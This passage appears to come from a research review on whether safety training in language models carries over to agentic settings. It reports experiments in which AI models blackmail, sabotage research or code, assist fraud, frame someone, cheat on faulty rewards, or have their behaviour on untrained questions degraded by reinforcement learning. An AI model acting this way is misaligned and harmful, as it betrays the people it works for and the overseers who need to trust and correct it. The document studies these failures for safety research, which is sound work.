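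One explanation is that a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining when safety training does not cover a situation, and pretraining data includes many stories about AI systems behaving badly. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Some of the trained behaviour seems to have been tied to the Claude character in the training data.

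Open models have similar trouble with ordinary requests. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) tested 19 open-weight models on 144 tasks with simulated tools, such as freeing up space on a nearly full disk. A careful agent would check which files matter before deleting any. All 19 models scored poorly on safety, typically because they acted at the first opportunity instead of gathering information.

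*SafePro* (2026) suggests that poor scores like these reflect a failure to apply knowledge rather than a lack of it. Models could often tell whether a professional task was unsafe when asked directly, but they were much less reliable at acting on that judgement when they received the same kind of task as agents.

More capable models do not necessarily keep their trained behaviour in new contexts. *No More, No Less* (2026) tested whether agents working in a computer terminal would use helpful information they found while ignoring instructions that were not part of the user's task. GPT-5.5 was the most capable agent tested but did relatively badly at this, while Claude Opus 4.7's score was much closer to its level of capability. Newer training has not eliminated misconduct either. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models sabotaging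 code and assisting fraud in experimental scenarios.

These tests show that good conduct in chat is weak evidence of good conduct in agentic work. They provide less evidence about PPO, because they evaluate finished models whose training differed in many ways. Safety training can also fail within chat when inputs differ from the training examples.

### Training that selects a conditional habit

Improving a model's performance on its training tasks can even make it worse at other tasks that need the same skill. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built models in which this happens. They put either "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" in front of each of a set of multiple-choice science questions, then used supervised fine-tuning to teach a model two ways of responding. As "Alice", it answered questions labelled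 A and refused those labelled B. As "Bob", it did the reverse. After fine-tuning, the model responded as each about half the time.

The researchers then ran reinforcement learning on A questions only, rewarding correct answers. The model came to respond as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on A questions rose from 40% to 63%, and its accuracy on the same kind of questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero. Training on B had the opposite effect.

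A simplified calculation explains the result. Treat the model as a weighted mixture of fixed policies, where policy i has weight w_i and average training reward r_i. The weights come from adjustable numbers η_i:

w_i = e^(η_i) / Σ_j e^(η_j)

The average reward is R̄ = Σ_i w_i r_i, and its slope with respect to η_i is

w_i (r_i − R̄)

Training therefore strengthens the policies that earn more than the current average. If Alice earns 0.6 on A questions, Bob earns 0, and each has a weight of one half, the average is 0.3 and the slopes are +0.15 for Alice and −0.15 for Bob. Behaviour on B questions does not enter the calculation, so it can change without affecting the reward.

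Barzdukas and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger model, with two different sets of questions in place of the labels, and with policies that differed in the language of their reasoning instead of their names:

| Version | Accuracy on trained questions | Accuracy on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Labels, 1-billion-parameter model | 40% → 63% | 40% → 0% |
| Labels, 27-billion-parameter model | 46% → 92% | 44% → 0% |
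| Two question sets, no labels | 17% → 34% | 37% → 0% |
| English or Chinese reasoning | 38% → 87% | 55% → 11% |

The reasoning-language version included a KL penalty with β = 0.04, which did not prevent the failure. A model can switch between habits it already has with very little increase in KL. On the trained questions, the share of answers with Chinese reasoning rose from 42% to 97%. That change accounts for about 0.7 nats, so the penalty for it was about 0.03, while average reward rose by 0.49. The software also measured the penalty only on the trained questions, so refusals on other questions added nothing to it.

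In another version the labels were years. The initial model mostly answered questions labelled 2024 and refused those with later labels. Training on 2025 questions and then on 2026 questions improved accuracy on each year in turn, but accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero. Regularly retraining a model on recent tasks might likewise fix each failure only after it appears. However, no policy in the mixture answered 2027 questions, so training could not have selected one that did.

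The researchers planted all these failures through supervised fine-tuning. The experiments therefore show that successful reinforcement learning can make behaviour worse elsewhere, but not that ordinary models contain such neatly opposed habits. The experiments used GRPO, but the calculation applies to any method that raises average reward, including PPO.

### When trained conduct carries over

Anthropic's later work shows that behaviour learned in chat can transfer to agentic tasks, depending on the training data. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets and tested it in three staged scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table gives average misconduct across the three.

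| Additional training data | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with better ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| More scenarios with better ethical reasoning | 85 million | 1% |
| Chats advising users on their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

The advice data did as well as the largest set of scenarios, although it had about a twenty-eighth as many tokens and looked much less like the test. It consisted only of conversations in which the user faced the dilemma and the model explained what to do and why. The quality of the explanations mattered a great deal. Before training, Claude had rewritten each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document describing the character and values intended for the model, and leaving out that step raised misconduct from 1% to 19%.

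The advice-trained model also did best overall in a broader automated assessment of misconduct. The broader assessment matters because training on scenarios that resemble a test can improve the test score without improving behaviour in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in less familiar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them.

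In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AI systems behaving well reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In tests with a smaller model, the benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Adding tool descriptions to chat-based training tasks also made behaviour improve faster in the staged scenarios, even though the tools were useless for those tasks. This small change in context apparently helped the model apply its training more widely.

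Earlier training also affects what a model learns from fine-tuning. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) report in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models can learn different values from identical fine-tuning if they were previously trained on documents describing different intended values.

Plaut's experiments add evidence that conduct trained directly in an agentic setting can last. After finding that the open models behaved unsafely, Plaut trained four of them for safety with DPO and then for helpfulness. The share of the safety gain that survived was

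persistence = (safety after both − safety after helpfulness only) / (safety after safety only − safety after helpfulness only)

For example, if the three scores were, in order, 1.84, 1.0 and 2.0, persistence would be 0.84/1.0, or 84%, which is the average Plaut found. The test tasks were new to the models but came from the same collection as the training tasks, so the result is stronger evidence that the behaviour survived further training than that it transferred to new settings. The safer models were also consistently less helpful.

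Anthropic's results are better evidence of transfer, but they have limits too. Most of the experiments used supervised fine-tuning, although Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects from reinforcement learning on the same prompts. They worked mainly with two classes of Claude model and warn that their tests cannot rule out misconduct in untested situations.

### Whether stopping earlier would have helped

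In CoinRun, an earlier checkpoint would probably have played worse and been no more likely to pursue the coin. Reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level earned the same reward throughout training, so no stopping point could make up for the lack of levels that separated the two goals. Langosco and colleagues did not compare checkpoints to test this.

In the mixture experiments, stopping early trades accuracy on one label for an equal amount on the other. If Alice and Bob each answer 60% of their own questions correctly, a model that responds as Alice half the time scores 30% on both labels. If training stops when the model responds as Alice 75% of the time, it scores 45% on A and 15% on B.

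Less reinforcement learning would not have fixed the gaps in Claude's safety training. Kutasov and colleagues found that behaviour kept improving during the harmlessness runs they studied. In MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment, stopping the stage with the faulty rewards before the models learned to cheat might have prevented the misconduct, but ending the later RLHF stage sooner would not have extended its effects to agentic tasks.

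The best evidence for early stopping comes from supervised fine-tuning. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained 12 open models on insecure code, with two random seeds each, and tested their checkpoints for broad misconduct. Seven runs showed misconduct, usually after the model had learned most of the coding task. In five of the seven, an earlier checkpoint had at least 90% of the final coding skill and did not misbehave statistically significantly more than a model trained on secure code. One run of DeepSeek-V3.1 reached 93% of its final coding skill by step 8 of 40, and its conduct then deteriorated sharply.

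The same approach failed when the training data consisted of reckless medical advice. All 12 models developed broad misconduct, on average less than 40% of the way through learning the task. No checkpoint avoided the misconduct while keeping 90% of the skill. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that training cannot separate dangerous medical advice from the harms their test measures because the two are too similar.

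Longer training can also undo other protections. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a way to limit how much fine-tuning strengthens the internal features linked to misconduct. The method reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95%, but the misalignment could return if fine-tuning continued long enough.

These results support stopping early when a model learns the intended task first and a harmful habit later. Finding the right checkpoint requires a test outside the training task, as it did in Jin and colleagues' card game. In the DeepSeek run, for example, the coding score was still rising slowly as the model's conduct deteriorated sharply.
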